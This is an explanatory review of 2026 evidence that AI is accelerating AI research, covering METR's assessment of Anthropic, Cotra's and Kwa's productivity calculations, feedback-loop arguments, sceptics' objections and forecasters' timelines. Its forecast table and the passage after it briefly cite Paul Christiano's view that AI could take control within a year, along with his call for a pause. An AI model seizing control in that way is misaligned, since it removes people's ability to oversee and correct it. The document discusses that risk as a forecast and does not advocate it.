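Anthropic's documents mostly agree with METR. The company's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires AI to have roughly doubled the pace. Its public report in August said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This agreement makes METR's result more credible, but it is not independent confirmation, because both assessments use Anthropic's data.

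### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates by how much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has four steps, each with its own assumption:

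1. **AI has roughly doubled the pace of capability.** This accepts METR's central estimate and its guess that most of the acceleration comes from AI.
2. **Better methods supplied all the extra progress.** If training compute grew no faster than before, researchers must have improved their methods about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.
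3. **Labour and compute for experiments matter equally.** In the simple formula she uses, the pace of research then rises with the square root of labour. To go 2 to 3 times as fast without extra compute, a company needs 4 to 9 times as much labour.
4. **Ideas get harder to find.** Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries faster. After several months, more labour is necessary just to keep up the new pace, so she raises the estimate to roughly tenfold.

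To illustrate the second step, suppose compute and better methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one, doubling the total from two to four requires three units from better methods, three times as much as before. If better methods used to contribute two units to compute's one, doubling the total from three to six requires five units from them, 2.5 times as much as before.

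The result depends heavily on the size of the original speed-up. The following table assumes that compute and methods used to contribute equally, and leaves out the fourth step:

| Speed-up of capability due to AI | Speed-up in finding better methods | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
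| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

So METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to 2.6 to 25 times as much labour. The third assumption matters almost as much. If compute has a weight of two thirds in research, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, a threefold speed-up in finding methods needs 27 times as much labour instead of nine. The more research depends on compute, the more productive AI must have made people to explain the same acceleration. A sceptic can argue that if a 27-fold increase is unbelievable, something other than AI must have caused part of the acceleration.

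Cotra compares her tenfold increase to a bubble in which everyone at Anthropic lives through ten days for each day outside, and so does everything ten times faster, including thinking, reading and typing. This is a stronger claim than a tenfold increase in the number of researchers, who would have to coordinate and wait for one another. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed by hiring any number of people.

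She finds some support in informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to say that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Such reports have been wrong before. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in spring 2026. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times faster. In a review that May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

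People also tend to confuse speed with value. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) typically thought AI had made them three times faster but had raised the value of their work only by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Someone who finishes ten times as many tasks may be doing many that were not worth doing before.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* also reports "early signs" that AI models are speeding up AI development. The company's best-known figure, from its post on recursive self-improvement, is that contributors to its code added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as contributors did between 2021 and 2024. The increase was recent, with the rate rising from 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026.

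Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asked how much more research such an increase implies. Coding is only part of the job. If code output rises by a factor M, and researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, a standard economic formula gives

researcher speed-up = M^β

With M = 8 and β = ½, the speed-up is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The formula assumes that AI helps only with code and that researchers divide their time sensibly.

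It also assumes that extra code can partly make up for less of the other work. Kwa varied this assumption and found that the result hardly changed:

| How easily code replaces other work | Code written per hour | Share of time on coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately (1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Easily (3) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

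If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers spend the time they save on thinking and planning. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extraordinarily fast, which would save them a great deal of time. If code is a good replacement, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller increase in speed is enough to produce that much code. The overall speedup to research is therefore nearly the same in both cases.

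The bigger problem is that a line of code may accomplish less than it used to, because AI may write longer programs that do the same thing. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for each task when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold. If AI also helps more with routine code than with important code, Kwa's estimate of the speed-up falls to around twofold.

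People also use AI to write programs that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. Such code may have some value, but counting its lines exaggerates its contribution to research. Kwa estimates a speed-up of about 2.5 times at Anthropic from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree, and one objected to drawing such a strong conclusion from a single measure.

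Progress also speeds up less than researchers do, because research needs compute too. Kwa cites a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which labour has a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. By this formula, if researchers work 2.5 times as fast, research speeds up by about 1.7 times. If better methods account for half of all progress and training compute for the other half, capability then improves only about 1.3 times as fast, which could easily be the total effect of an eightfold increase in code.

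That makes Cotra's estimate for October look surprisingly high. If researchers worked about 2.5 times faster in the second quarter, their speed-up would have had to quadruple in roughly five months to become tenfold. That could have happened, since Anthropic released or tested several stronger models in that time, and the speed-up staff reported rose from four times in March to 12 times in October. But hiring and other factors may have contributed more to the acceleration than METR thinks, or the true acceleration may be nearer the lower end of METR's range. The evidence that the pace doubled is much stronger than the evidence that labour increased tenfold.

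### Choosing what to try

Writing code faster helps only if researchers know which experiments to run. As AI takes over the programming, choosing experiments becomes a larger part of the remaining work, and choosing them well is also the best way to save scarce compute.

A laboratory's research directors also have to choose which problems to work on, and they often don't know for years whether they chose well. In an April 2026 document that Kwa quotes, Anthropic described the acceleration from AI as concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement.

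Seven months later, models still did poorly on tasks that require such judgement. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On tasks with clear answers, however, models continued to improve exponentially.

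Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the difference, because there is no quick way to check a new research direction as there is for code. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. The most important unknown for forecasts is whether AI's research judgement will improve as quickly as its coding has, or whether people will still have to supply that judgement long after AI does the rest of the work.

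### Nearer automation and a stronger loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's assessment strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than people thought. He considers it moderate evidence that, once this happens, progress will keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

If METR is right, AI already contributes far more to research than Davidson expected, and its contribution is growing faster. Less of the work would then remain for AI to take over, and it would be taking over the rest more quickly, which suggests that automation is nearer. This argument doesn't depend on what happens after automation.

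The second conclusion depends on whether the loop can sustain acceleration with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson divides the loop into three stages:

- **Better models provide more research labour.** The models gained about two years' worth of progress on the index, which he would not have expected to produce so much extra labour. He now thinks this stage is much stronger than he did before.
- **More labour increases the total research effort.** Progress sped up although training compute did not grow faster, so extra labour cannot be nearly useless without extra compute. But compute could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. He thinks this stage is only slightly stronger.
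- **More research effort produces better models.** Some of the acceleration probably came from factors other than AI, perhaps because progress had become easier to make. This makes the stage a bit stronger.

His reasoning implies that anyone who accepts that progress sped up has to conclude that at least one stage is stronger than it seemed, unless hiring or compute for experiments also started growing faster. A reader who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should therefore believe more firmly that research effort produces large gains. The exception is a real possibility, though, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from compute for experiments, and Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

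The first conclusion is better supported, mainly because Anthropic's research in 2026 resembles what it forecasts. AI took over more and more of the work, and progress sped up. A software intelligence explosion would begin after AI had taken over all the work, and it would have to continue without more chips, whereas Anthropic kept getting more chips throughout the period. Even if the feedback loop were too weak to sustain itself, progress could double in speed while AI replaced people, then slow down when the replacement was complete.

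Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but that "it could still go either way". He also stresses that progress would become much faster after full automation even if it did not continue to accelerate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Davidson gives this little weight because METR was not confident in the finding and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks.

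### What sceptics make of the evidence

The writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI helps improve AI but doubts that this feedback loop is strong enough to keep accelerating progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimated in September that the loop would need to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself. Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in the same month that a loop less than twice as strong would be enough to sustain itself.

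METR's report came out six weeks later and weakens part of Naam's case. He had argued that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR found some in data he could not have seen. His argument about resources is less affected, and Cotra's calculation supports it. By her formula, doubling the original pace takes nine times as much labour and quadrupling it takes 49 times as much, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. Progress will still accelerate if AI increases labour fast enough. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he expects very rapid progress without an explosion.

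*Lossy self-improvement*, the title of a 2026 essay, is a good name for the objection that large gains in one activity become small gains in the next. At Anthropic, contributors wrote eight times as much code, researchers may have worked two or three times faster, and the pace of model improvement rose by a smaller factor still. Research can still accelerate despite these losses if the initial gain is very large, but nobody can infer runaway self-improvement from the speed of programmers.

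Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a response to an earlier forecast of an intelligence explosion, argued that competition between companies was probably the main driver of progress in 2025. Competition leads companies to hire more people and spend more on compute, and it is hard to separate those effects from AI's help when measuring one company's progress.

A more specific objection is that Anthropic's Mythos models may have caused a one-time jump in scores without any lasting change in pace. Anthropic's largest models belonged to its Opus family until 2026, when the company introduced the larger and stronger Mythos family. If the switch caused a one-time jump, a straight line through points before and after it would be too steep. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone fit this explanation, but argues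 that the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out, because scores kept rising quickly after the jump.

Progress may have both jumped and sped up. dprkay fitted METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper line, whose slope was 1.63 times the old one. Starting the change ten weeks later, to allow time for the new model to affect research, raised this to 1.69. On this reading, the arrival of a larger model family explains part of the apparent doubling in pace, but a substantial acceleration remains. dprkay tentatively thinks the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached roughly twice only recently. That would also help explain the rapid rise from Kwa's estimate to Cotra's.

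One problem with this objection is that a much larger model should need much more training compute, yet METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. To reconcile the two, dprkay suggests that Mythos may have been on the compute trend set by Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 fell well below it. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic has not published the compute figures.

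nostalgebraist's explanation of the capability scores, a one-time gain from reinforcement learning that reached OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, would also fit METR's graph. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which were still poor at the time, so it is fair to ask why the same pattern should need that explanation a year later. METR saw evidence bearing on this and still gave AI most of the credit, but at least one Anthropic researcher disagreed. The published report quotes this researcher's preferred explanation as a factor other than AI, and the factor itself is redacted.

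Under all these alternatives, the pace should settle down once the new family or the new method has had its effect. If AI is the main cause, Anthropic's line should get steeper again as its models improve, and other companies should see a similar change when they use equally strong models. Data from a few more model generations would distinguish the explanations much better than reanalyzing the existing points.

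### Forecasts after the assessment

METR's report led several forecasters to revise their dates within days. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, made one of the largest changes. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones. A superhuman AI researcher is the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. A "top-expert-dominating" AI could automate all white-collar work. The main forecasts of 2026 are as follows:

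| Forecaster | Prediction | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | Very rapid progress, with a risk that AI takes control | Takeover possible within 6 to 12 months of November 2026 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
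| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Jack Clark | AI that could build its own successor without people | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contains the forecasts of Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Patel, a podcaster, as well as Mowshowitz's own. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave his in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) in May, six months before METR's report. The forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different events. Christiano describes a danger that he thinks could arrive within a year and calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Lifland and colleagues also want companies and governments to slow AI down, but their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately does.

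Lifland and colleagues start from a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI, after allowing for METR's view that other factors caused some of the doubling. They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive. Extrapolating the recent improvement in models' research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating its staff's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to simulations that match the 1.7-times speed-up, gives a median of February 2027. The median is later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

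The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them extend trends at Anthropic, and several rely on METR's estimate. The group's record is another reason for caution. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast gave a chance of under 4% that the acceleration would reach at least 1.7 times by November. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, then put the chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029 at 50%. The surprise is a good reason to shorten forecast timelines, but a model that was so wrong about the present may also be wrong about the next year. Lifland and colleagues examined possible reasons for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

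Mowshowitz expects something close to a superhuman researcher by the end of 2028 if nobody slows progress down, but he thinks some people are overreacting to the report by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the normal case. He points out that small differences in the rate of acceleration change the date a lot. The companies have also become more open about the possibility. Clark reproduces a statement, signed by chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among others, which says that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It adds that the effect on the pace of progress is hard to predict.

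Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress from a programming assistant to an independent developer, but they disagreed about what would follow and when. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

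The sample cannot show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part. They found participants through papers on recursive self-improvement and through recommendations, so people interested in the subject were probably over-represented. University and company researchers may be divided both because company researchers see the strongest models first and because they work among people who expect those models to succeed. Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to reserve their most capable research systems increasingly for internal use, which would make it even harder for outsiders to tell how much AI is speeding up its own development.
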